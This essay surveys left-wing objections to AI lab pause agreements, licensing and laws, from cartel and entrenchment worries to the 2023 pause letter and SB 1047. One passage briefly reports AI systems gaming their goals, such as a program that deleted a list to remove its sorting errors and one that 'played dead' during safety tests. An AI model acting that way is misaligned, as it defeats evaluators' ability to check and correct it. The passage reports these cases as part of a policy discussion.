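# Left critiques of AI lab agreements, pauses and other coordination remedies for the AI race

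## The race among AI labs and the left's three objections

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. These companies are known as frontier developers, or labs, and each tries to release stronger models before its rivals do. Many people inside and outside the labs fear that this speed leaves too little time to make the models safe. They worry that someone may use a model to build a weapon or attack critical systems, or that people may lose control of one. Coordination remedies are proposals for the competitors to slow down or take precautions together, through promises, agreements, laws or treaties. A pause halts the training of the most capable models for a time. Pacing, a term the labs adopted in 2026, slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. A binding limit is a rule that a state enforces on every developer,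 whether or not the developer agrees.

Critics on the left, from antitrust lawyers to socialists, have raised three main objections to coordination remedies for the AI race. They argue that coordination forms a cartel, entrenches the leading firms, and leaves the profit motive intact. Others on the left want to use the law to slow the labs. Understanding most of this disagreement requires an account of why the labs race.

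### Why no lab slows alone

An early statement of that account came from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI. Their 2019 paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the race as a possible collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it does better by defecting. In the paper's terms, companies cooperate by maintaining an acceptable level of spending on safety, security and social impact, and defect by cutting that spending to move faster. A company that cuts moves ahead of others in the expected order of arrival, which gives them a reason to cut as well.

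Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which together make unsafe products expensive for the firm that sells them. They thought these pressures were weaker for AI because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Their argument depends on at least a moderate advantage from being first, and they conceded that latecomers often do better in other industries. By July 2026, though, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a letter, covered in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, that rests on the same reasoning.

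### The two-lab table

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard puzzle of game theory in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, and both end up worse off for it. An invented example with two labs shows how it works. The market is worth 2,000. Racing costs a lab 600 and slowing costs it 200. Labs that move at the same speed split the market evenly, while a lab that races alone takes 1,600 and leaves its rival 400. After costs, the profits are these:

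| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A 800, B 800 | A 200, B 1,000 |
| **Lab A races** | A 1,000, B 200 | A 400, B 400 |

If Lab B slows, Lab A earns 1,000 by racing and 800 by slowing. If Lab B races, Lab A earns 400 by racing and 200 by slowing. Lab A earns 200 more by racing in both cases, and Lab B faces the same choice, so both race and earn 400 each when both could have earned 800 by slowing.

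Trusting Lab B more does not make slowing the better choice for Lab A. Let *p* be the probability that Lab A assigns to Lab B's slowing. Slowing earns Lab A an expected 800*p* + 200(1 − *p*), or 200 + 600*p*. Racing earns it 1,000*p* + 400(1 − *p*), or 400 + 600*p*. Racing therefore earns 200 more at every value of *p*, even when Lab A is certain that Lab B will slow. Slowing becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change. Askell and colleagues name four ways to change them: increasing the gain from mutual cooperation, reducing the loss from cooperating alone, reducing the gain from cheating, and increasing the loss if everyone defects. In the table, a fine of more than 200 on racing is enough. With a fine of 300, a lone racer keeps 700, which is less than the 800 it would earn by slowing.

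The left's suspicion starts from the absence of safety in this arithmetic. If "slow" is replaced with "hold down output", the table describes a cartel, a group of competitors who limit output, price or innovation for their joint gain. In an example from Lumen Learning's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an economics textbook chapter, two firms earn $1,000 each if they both restrict output and $400 each if both expand. If one cheats, it earns $1,500 and the other earns $200. Cartels are unstable for the same reason that labs race. Macmillan's *The Prisoner's Dilemma* also applies the puzzle to fishing fleets, where the public would like the cooperation to hold because otherwise the fish run out.

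Nobody can tell from the labs' profits alone which of these cases the AI race resembles. The market is worth 2,000 in every cell, so customers pay the same whether the labs race or slow. The extra 800 that the two labs share by slowing is money they no longer spend on racing, and their customers get models that improve more slowly. Let *U* be the customers' loss from waiting and *H* the expected harm that the slowdown spares everyone outside the labs. The public gains if *H* is larger than *U* and loses if it is smaller, but the table includes neither number. More elaborate models leave the same gap. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates a coordinated pace for three labs and points out that it is the best pace for the labs jointly, since the calculation leaves out benefits to consumers and losses to outsiders.

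Askell and colleagues noted that a price war is also a collective action problem among companies, but one that the public mostly welcomes. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving it. The public does want other collective action problems solved, such as pollution. Askell and colleagues also wrote that companies that agree to keep up their spending on safety can go on competing in research and development. A pause or a pacing deal restrains the research itself, so it goes well beyond the cooperation they had in mind and comes much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

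A single-round model is also too pessimistic. Suppose the labs choose again every year, and each responds to a breach by racing permanently. A lab that cheats gains 200 once and then loses 400 in every later year. If it values next year's money at least a third as much as this year's, it does better to keep slowing. The same calculation holds a cartel together when its members meet every year. The deal works only if each lab can see what the other is doing and a cheater can still be punished in later years. Askell and colleagues warned that very fast progress would make the race more like a single round.

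Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the danger that the firms themselves face. Two profit-maximizing firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, while a safety threshold (the state of safety research, for example) rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits permanently. When the risk is low, the firms race, because no other pair of strategies is stable. At middling risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk only pacing is. Secrecy undermines pacing, since a firm that can hide its internal models for a while builds a larger lead before its rival can respond. So self-interest can slow a race without government intervention if the firms face enough danger and can watch each other.

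### From promise to treaty

The remedies differ in who binds whom. A promise binds only the lab that makes it, and usually not very tightly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is such a promise, with no penalties and no limit on speed. In the two-lab table, a lab that keeps a promise to slow while its rival races earns 200. Lone restraint does a little better in Gan's model. When one of the three labs cuts its research to the coordinated pace, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule binding all three would cut it to 6 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption borrowed from a worked scenario, so the levels are weak evidence, but at each degree of restraint Gan tries, lone restraint achieves only 27 to 30 percent of what a common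 rule does.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the most developed design for a pause agreement between labs, which comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers check new models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other labs stop work on similar models until the danger is understood and the fix meets a set standard. Such an agreement could break American antitrust law, which treats some agreements between competitors, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. Felstead thinks a lab that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are riskier, and a formal pact is riskiest of all, because the features that make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating) also prove that a conspiracy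 exists. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists pauses alongside joint safety testing and the sharing of incident reports, but a pause is harder to justify legally because the other two leave each lab free to go as fast as it likes.

An antitrust exemption, which lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise punish, would remove that danger but leave the labs to write the terms. If Congress instead required developers to stop at a stated threshold, Felstead argues, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because the labs would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. A law also works like the fine in the two-lab table, making it better for each lab to slow down whatever its rival does. But it binds only the labs under one government, so a lab in another country could take the lone racer's 1,000. Treaties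 are meant to bind labs across countries, though they are the hardest remedy to obtain.

### The three objections

The cartel objection is that labs which agree to slow down are acting as a cartel, with safety as the excuse. It applies most to agreements and antitrust exemptions, and much less to a statute. It comes mainly from the antimonopoly left, critics who want concentrated corporate power broken up or regulated through competition law. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers in the United States, said there was "no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion", according to Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but they don't object to safety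 talks as such and propose how to structure them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the cartel objection from the right, against the essay on pacing that Anthropic's chief executive published in September 2026.

Even a well-meant rule can entrench the leading firms, because a freeze keeps everyone in place and heavy compliance costs weigh most on small companies. The entrenchment objection therefore applies to laws and treaties as much as to private deals. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger and hurt* (2026), David Bellamy, whose institute builds open-source models and by his estimate trails the leaders by about six months, argues that freezing that gap would make it hard to compete. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects locked-out rivals to sell themselves to an incumbent or close. Bellamy has a commercial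 interest in his position, as the leading labs do in theirs. However, Askell and colleagues cite research showing that technological races with no finish line tend to produce a single dominant leader, so a market without a pause may not stay open either. The antimonopoly left shares the entrenchment objection with critical AI scholars, who stress the technology's present harms and the power of the firms that build it. Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, raised market dominance in response to the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, she adds that talk of hypothetical risks distracts from regulation needed now. Decolonial critics, who see global AI rules as repeating colonial relations between rich and poor countries, worry that a freeze would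 also lock in the ranking of countries.

The profit objection is that coordination will either fail or serve the firms as long as they are run for profit. Every figure in the two-lab table is a profit. A lab that signs because slowing pays 800 will leave when racing pays more, and if the deal does hold, the 800 still goes to the lab's owners. This objection comes from the socialist left, which sees private ownership and production for profit as the root problem. *Socialism After AI*, in The Ideas Letter, discusses Aaron Benanav's version of this diagnosis, in which profit is the single criterion guiding capitalism, much as gross output guided state socialism. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), on Schneier on Security, gives an example from medicine. AI could leave each doctor more time per patient, or a practice's managers could fire four of its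 five doctors and give the remaining one five times the patients, and market incentives decide which happens. The essay also treats the technology and the economic system as separate choices, which a socialist may well dispute.

Fudenberg and Koh's result is evidence against the strong form of the profit objection, because the firms in their model care only about profit and still pace themselves when the danger to them is high. It supports a weaker form, because those firms count a disaster only as the end of their own earnings and so accept some levels of danger that the public would refuse. Askell and colleagues assumed purely profit-driven companies as a worst case but did not believe the assumption, and they add that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Safety advocates respond differently, arguing that a publicly owned lab could also race, for national power or prestige,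 and that binding limits are needed whoever owns the labs.

### A divided left

None of these strands represents the whole left, and the same person often holds parts of several. Critical AI scholars who distrust a pause among companies may want far stricter rules from the state. Kak and Myers West, for example, argued for binding limits over voluntary remedies. As co-executive directors of AI Now, they called the US Senate's nine closed "insight forums" on AI a stalling tactic and said that lists of proposals were no substitute for enforceable law.

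Some on the left support a slowdown outright. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, a post in the newsletter One Thousand Means, argues that the AI safety movement underrates the organized left as a partner in slowing frontier AI development. It holds that distrust of corporations is reason enough to support a slowdown, even for readers who doubt that AI could end humanity. It also describes some form of nationalization as an appealing way out of the race, so it accepts the socialist diagnosis while still supporting a slowdown.

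The sharpest open disagreement is over moratoria, legal halts to an activity such as building data centers until stated conditions are met. In remarks collected in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Holly Buck argues that left-wing support for them is misguided, because a moratorium would not stop AI development and would only change its geopolitics, the companies' strategies and who gets access to the services. Aaron Regunberg answers that private investment is moving too fast for ordinary regulation to catch up, and that a halt is the only leverage the public has to force democratic control. Regunberg's case depends on the companies needing those sites badly enough to bargain for them instead of building elsewhere, which is Buck's concern.

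## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

The left's argument over halting AI goes back to March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could continue other AI research and keep selling their existing systems.

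The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Some early signatures were fake, including one for China's president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, and the institute began checking each new name. The count passed 30,000 within six months and stood at 31,810 in August 2026, so almost everyone who signed did so in 2023.

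No lab paused. Max Tegmark, the institute co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the labs, and that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". This fits the two-lab table, because a letter changes none of the profits in it. A government moratorium could have changed those profits, but no government imposed one.

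Tegmark still considers the letter a success because it brought the dangers of AI into the mainstream, The Decoder reported in *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be winning the longer fight over public opinion. The institute claimed more in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), listing a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House, all of which came after the letter. But in the same months ChatGPT was spreading and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google to warn the public, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

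### The hype objection

The research the institute cited included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that large language models damage the environment, amplify social biases and string words together without reference to meaning. Google had forced Gebru out after a dispute over a draft of the paper. On 31 March 2023 the four answered the letter in a joint statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

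The four objected first to the letter's vocabulary. The institute had written of "powerful digital minds" and of systems that compete with human intelligence. The four replied that such language leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text and so to trust the output too much, and that it shifts responsibility away from the builders. Meanwhile, they said, companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading, and power was collecting in a few hands. They traced the institute's priorities to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future. They also objected that the letter's footnotes listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, as though nobody had yet suffered from it.

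They wrote that the letter addressed none of the present harms, which is too strong. Two of the demands overlap:

| | Open letter | Stochastic Parrots authors |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to tell synthetic media from real | Asked for | Asked for |
| Companies answerable for harm from their systems | Asked for | Asked for |
| New regulators and tracking of large computing resources | Asked for | Not mentioned |
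| Disclosure of training data and model design | Not mentioned | Asked for |
| Rules against exploitative labor practices | Not mentioned | Asked for |
| Halt to training above GPT-4 | Asked for | No position |

The Stochastic Parrots statement never opposes a halt. It comes closest when it describes the race as a set of decisions driven by the profit motive and rejects the idea that society can choose only the race's speed. If the labs simply stopped for six months, the same companies would then go back to building the same products for the same reasons. This is a good argument against a pause with no other measures. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a good deal of regulation alongside its pause, though not for the rules the statement treats as most important.

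Builders' accountability does not depend on how capable their systems are, but the dismissal of human-competitive machines has aged badly. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) begins with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give hard problems to Anthropic's model Claude. When he does, Claude produces an impressive solution within minutes, even to problems that have stumped the team. This is one man's account, relayed by a friend, and skill at engineering does not prove that a machine has a mind. Still, it shows a machine competing with people at skilled work, which the four had put down to hype in 2023.

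Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, made a historical version of the objection in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Torres argued that longtermists promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task, as humanity's savior, that billionaires believed them, and that companies then set out to build it. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported some support for this in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the cover story of Jacobin's winter issue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for arguing that AGI could kill everyone, played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. A tweet is thin evidence, but Lovely also notes that Open Philanthropy, the leading funder of AI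 safety groups, gave OpenAI $30 million two years before OpenAI set up a for-profit arm. People who warn about AI therefore have some reason to worry that they are advertising it, and to choose their words carefully, but this does not change the case for a halt.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute went further, telling Lovely that the industry was using talk of extinction to "take all the air out of the room" and prevent meaningful action. Lovely tested this claim against a second open statement, from May 2023, whose single sentence called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) covered the statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By Lovely's count, most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics, and they included nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM and no Meta executives. He asked why the tech giants' leaders hadn't signed if they wanted to spread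 the idea.

His count is flawed because Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed, and they ran two of the leading labs. But the sentence made no demands of them, whereas the March letter had called on them to stop. Altman's warnings also faded as OpenAI approached profitability. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and by November he was saying he didn't expect extinction, which would be odd if he were trying to promote fear. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies biased AI, suggested to Lovely that companies that have to be the bad guy would rather the danger were abstract and far off. Her explanation fits the record better than a conspiracy does, and it also fits Microsoft's lobbying in 2023 to keep models such as ChatGPT out of the EU's AI law.

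A related complaint is that worry about extinction takes money and attention from present harms. Raji told Lovely that the safety camp has far more money and power than the ethics camp, and Lovely reports an estimate that $144 million went to AI safety start-ups and nonprofits in 2022. But corporate investment in AI came to more than $600 billion between 2020 and 2022, so the two camps are fighting over a very small sum by comparison.

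### Who would have gained from a halt

*Diabolus ex machina* (2023), Paul Demarty's article in the British communist newspaper Weekly Worker, asked who would benefit from a pause. His cynical answer was OpenAI. It had the best model on the market, so a pause might look like a way to stop Google from catching up. He also considered OpenAI's cap on profits, at 100 times the money invested, barely a cap at all. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued instead that OpenAI was the main target and that a halt at GPT-4's level would give every other company time to catch up.

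A made-up example helps to decide between them. Suppose OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, scores 100 on some measure of capability, a rival's scores 80, and each lab gains 10 points in six months. Without a pause they reach 110 and 90, and the gap stays at 20. The letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so with a pause OpenAI stays at 100 while the rival climbs to 90, and the gap falls to 10. A faster rival, gaining 30 points, would draw level with OpenAI either way, at 110 without the pause and at 100 with it.

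Spinellis is right about the letter as the institute wrote it, because no lab below the threshold loses ground to the leader and OpenAI gains at most protection from being overtaken. Demarty's view would be stronger in two cases. OpenAI could spend the six months on research that doesn't count as training, then use the new ideas in its next model. And if the halt ended only for labs that met costly safety conditions, richer companies would get through first. Entrenchment is a more serious worry when a rule stops every lab at its current level, which is the kind of freeze David Bellamy feared for his open-source institute. Tegmark has since given small developers more to worry about by calling for strict control of open-source models and comparing sharing them to handing out blueprints for biological weapons.

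Demarty's suspicion of Musk was reasonable, but he wrongly grouped Musk with Altman as partners whom Google had to catch. Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms in 2018, and his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. By January 2024 he had his own lab, xAI. This makes him look like a competitor of OpenAI, the company the letter would have stopped first. Mitchell made a related charge in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters. She also complained that nobody knew what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". This second complaint is more useful, because a government enforcing a limit would have to settle the definition whoever had paid for the letter.

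Demarty also offered a kinder explanation for the letter, that its backers sincerely believed in longtermism. He thinks the doctrine leads to absurd results, such as letting a 5 percent chance of human extinction in 2300 outweigh the certainty that millions of people will die of hunger and preventable disease this year. He doubts that anybody can calculate such odds.

Demarty takes more seriously the longtermists' favorite thought experiment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. This is an AI told to make as many paperclips as it can, and it ends up killing people for the iron in their blood. Demarty writes that capitalist firms already behave this way, pursuing irrational goals with great efficiency. He expects AI to make existing dangers more potent, possibly much more, but to pursue only the goals that its human masters set. He proposes that people not invent the paperclip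 AI, which he says they need no more than a new generation of nuclear weapons. This would be a permanent refusal to build some systems, which goes much further than the six-month pause he criticizes.

### The word "frontier"

*How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), a Jacobin essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, does not mention the letter but criticizes the word that labs and safety researchers use for the most capable models. They argue that talk of a frontier excused conquest and exploitation in American history and now gives AI companies the same kind of permission. Gold miners in California trespassed on public land and were still allowed to stake private claims to what they found. AI companies trained their models on copyrighted work without a settled legal right to it and, when the essay appeared, had paid no significant penalty. OpenAI paid dozens of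 Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of which described murder and child abuse.

None of this is an argument against slowing down. Nathan Sanders and Schneier want countries to cooperate rather than compete, with a global floor for regulation. They point out that if the United States does nothing, Europe's rules begin to look like unilateral disarmament, the same situation as in the two-lab table but with governments as the players. They also want a publicly run alternative to corporate AI and suggest capping profits or paying everyone a dividend from automation. A pause that left the gains in private hands would not achieve most of what they want.

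Their complaint about the word has a practical side that they do not pursue. A rule for the frontier covers only the newest models, as the institute's pause did, and not the products that already affect people. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results only for models probably larger than any they had trained by then. Lovely reported that Myers West called such thresholds a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung, policy chief at the AI governance think tank GovAI, told Lovely he would like some regulation of current models too, but that rules for future systems are much easier to pass.

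### Extinction risk from the left

Lovely's Jacobin article accepted both the danger of extinction and the socialist account of its cause, which neither the Stochastic Parrots statement nor Demarty had done. Lovely complained that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone, while Hinton and Bengio were warning of it. In a 2022 survey he cites, nearly half of machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 percent or more.

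Demarty argues that machines will pursue only their masters' goals. Lovely gives the standard reply of safety researchers, that a system can follow its instructions in ways nobody wanted. One program, built to remove sorting errors from a list, deleted the list. Another "played dead" during safety tests. These small laboratory cases show that goals can go wrong. They don't show that a system could escape control, but they undercut the idea that the only problem is who gives the orders.

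Lovely argues that competition makes the danger likely. When Microsoft released a search engine built on OpenAI's technology, Google declared a "code red", adjusted the level of risk it would accept and released its chatbot Bard over the objections of staff, one of whom called it a pathological liar. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 but stayed after the company raised their pay. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. Within a week, Altman, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, who stood to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, had reversed the decision and removed most of the directors behind it. Lovely takes this as proof that financial interests prevail. It is good evidence that investors and employees can overrule a charity's board. But he also reports that the board acted out of distrust of Altman and had no immediate safety concern, so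 it is weak evidence that people put profit ahead of caution in this case.

Lovely's article also gives reasons to doubt that profit explains everything. A developer at one lab told him that the leaders seek profit mainly as a way to raise funds, since they expect AI to make money obsolete, and that the investors then press for returns. Others want glory, or to live forever. Lovely also borrows the idea of the unilateralist's curse, in which a single actor can ruin things for a whole group. Suppose twenty people could each start a lab, all of them fear a catastrophe, and each has a one in ten chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Capitalism makes this worse by giving the boldest founder billions of dollars, but the probability would be the same for twenty governments or twenty public laboratories. The curse is therefore a reason to put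 a binding limit on everyone, but it has little bearing on who should own the labs.

Lovely wants a slowdown so that the public has time to decide how the technology develops, and he supports both national rules and cooperation between the United States and China. He warns that if socialists refuse to discuss what future systems might do, lawmakers will listen only to technologists who are willing to. He discloses that he has been part of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement closely tied to AI safety, and once received a grant from one of its funds. Critics of longtermism can reasonably take these ties into account when judging his views, though the ties have no bearing on what Google did with Bard.

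### The dispute in 2026

Some on the left have since moved towards his position. Jacobin reviewed his book *Obsolete* in September 2026. The review's summary names extreme disruption to jobs and security dangers as major threats, and says that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. An op-ed on the progressive site Common Dreams argues that nobody can dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while companies are planning to build it. It praises Senator Bernie Sanders, who later called for a pause himself, for bringing the subject into progressive politics. But *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* still tries to persuade left-wing organizers that AI has dangerous capabilities at all, even if they don't accept the risk of extinction.

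The Future of Life Institute has also changed its position. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025 calls for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than four times as many signatures as the 2023 letter. The public support condition partly answers the Stochastic Parrots response to that letter, which called for the people most affected by AI to have a say. In March 2026 the institute published another declaration, warning that AI companies are concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Concentrated power was one of the harms that the response had accused the institute of ignoring.

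## Licensing frontier developers and the entrenchment objection

On 16 May 2023, less than two months after the open letter, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Models would have to pass specific tests, including one for whether they can copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman did not want the letter's six-month pause. In the transcript published as Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), he wonders what the labs would do when it ended, and whether they would just pause for another six months.

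A license is a much stronger remedy than a promise. Suppose that in the two-lab table an agency withdraws the license of any lab that races. A lone racer spends 600 but can no longer sell its model, so it loses 600 instead of earning the 800 it would have made by slowing. Like any statute, a licensing law avoids the antitrust trouble of a private pact. But whoever issues licenses decides who may compete. The head of the leading lab asked Congress for a permit system and offered to send a list of tests, which made it easy to suspect that the incumbents were writing their own rules.

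Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. But during the hearing he had warned that rules can help big companies get bigger, and that the labs would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked money and scientists. Josh Hawley, a Republican, said agencies usually end up serving the companies they are meant to regulate, and he preferred to let people harmed by AI sue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, described regulatory capture as a show of regulation, "more like greenwashing", that imposes burdens only the big players can bear.

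Altman had raised much the same danger a moment earlier. He wanted the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with lighter rules for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to train a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He said it would be more accurate to base it on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents.

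So the proposal was never simply an attempt to crush small rivals, but it did leave room for the leading labs to influence the rules. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested that a range of experts and organizations help develop and update the standards. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to lead, Altman saw benefits as well as dangers, because there would be fewer labs to "keep a careful eye on". A few labs are probably easier to inspect than many, but a regulator that comes to rely on there being only a few has little reason to help new ones enter.

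### Costs and capture

Fixed compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. A hypothetical $10 million annual safety audit would take 2 percent of revenue at a firm with $500 million in revenue, and half at a startup with $20 million. The startup would probably avoid building the regulated kind of model.

Exempting firms below a revenue threshold removes most of this problem. If the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, the $20 million firm pays nothing, and only its larger rivals pay for the audit. However, the threshold creates a cliff. A lab with $499 million in revenue and a 20 percent profit margin earns $99.8 million. At $501 million it earns $100.2 million but keeps only $90.2 million after paying for the audit, and its revenue has to reach about $549 million before it is as well off as it was below the threshold. A lab that doubles its revenue every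 year would cross that range in about seven weeks, so the cliff matters mainly to slow-growing firms. Among the firms the law covers, the largest keep an advantage, since a company with $20 billion in revenue spends only 0.05 percent of it on the same audit.

Exemptions do much less to prevent regulatory capture. Regulators need to know how models work, and most of the people who know work for the labs. When officials invite those firms to help write the rules, the rules tend to move toward what the firms already do. Kak and Myers West made this complaint about Senator Chuck Schumer's closed forums, which they described as dominated by industry. The forums' report proposed $32 billion in public money for AI research and development, and Kak and Myers West feared that much of it would strengthen the companies that own the infrastructure.

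They instead wanted rules requiring companies to show that a product is safe before releasing it, which is close to a license. They disagreed with Altman mostly about scope and control. He wanted tests for a few frontier models, while they also wanted fair competition and protection from AI's most harmful uses.

The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* extends the complaint to safety work in general. It argues that the interest of governments and philanthropists in extinction risk tied governments more closely to the industry, because most of the resulting efforts were voluntary and led by companies. Its examples include the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up to test advanced models. According to AI Now, companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, set or helped set many of the institutes' standards.

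AI Now cites the American institute's partnership with Scale AI to evaluate models and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. These are better evidence that the institute depends on the companies than that they have captured it. An institute can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and the developer can refuse as long as cooperation is voluntary. The obvious remedy is a law that compels access, along with government scientists able to judge what they find. The labs' response to California's attempt at such a law is the best test of AI Now's suspicion.

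### California's SB 1047

In 2024, Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or systems of similar capability. He said these would cost over $100 million to train. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener explained that their developers would have to check for serious risks in advance and act to reduce them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill would also create a public computing cluster to let more people take part in developing AI. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would require third-party audits from 2028 and let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

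The bill was designed with the entrenchment objection in mind. A startup with $20 million could not have trained a covered model, and the cluster would have lowered its costs. A good part of the organized left backed the bill. Its sponsors counted the Service Employees International Union, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions among its supporters. The screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a leading feminist group also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to support it, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

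The bill's three co-sponsors included both an AI safety group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and a progressive advocacy group worried about corporate power, Economic Security California Action. The third was the youth group Encode Justice. When the bill's successor became law in 2025, Economic Security California Action's affiliate, the Economic Security Project, said that tech executives had controlled AI without guardrails and had never had to consider its benefits beyond their own profits or growth.

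Congressional Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, a progressive from Silicon Valley, urged Newsom to veto the bill, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. They argued that it could stifle innovation and pointed to work already under way in Congress. Their objections concerned growth and which government should act, and had little in common with the left's worry about concentrated power.

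The industry also used the entrenchment objection. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill would burden the frontier models that startups build on and favor the largest companies, which prefer "derivative" versions of existing models. The direct version of this argument is weak, because only a very well-funded startup could spend $100 million on training. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched, made the better argument that the bill would burden open-source development and so limit startups' access to advanced models, leaving them more reliant on proprietary systems. A revenue or computing threshold does not prevent this, because a small firm can be exempt from a law and still lose the free model its product depends on. Newsom vetoed the bill, so it is unknown whether any company would have withheld its open models.

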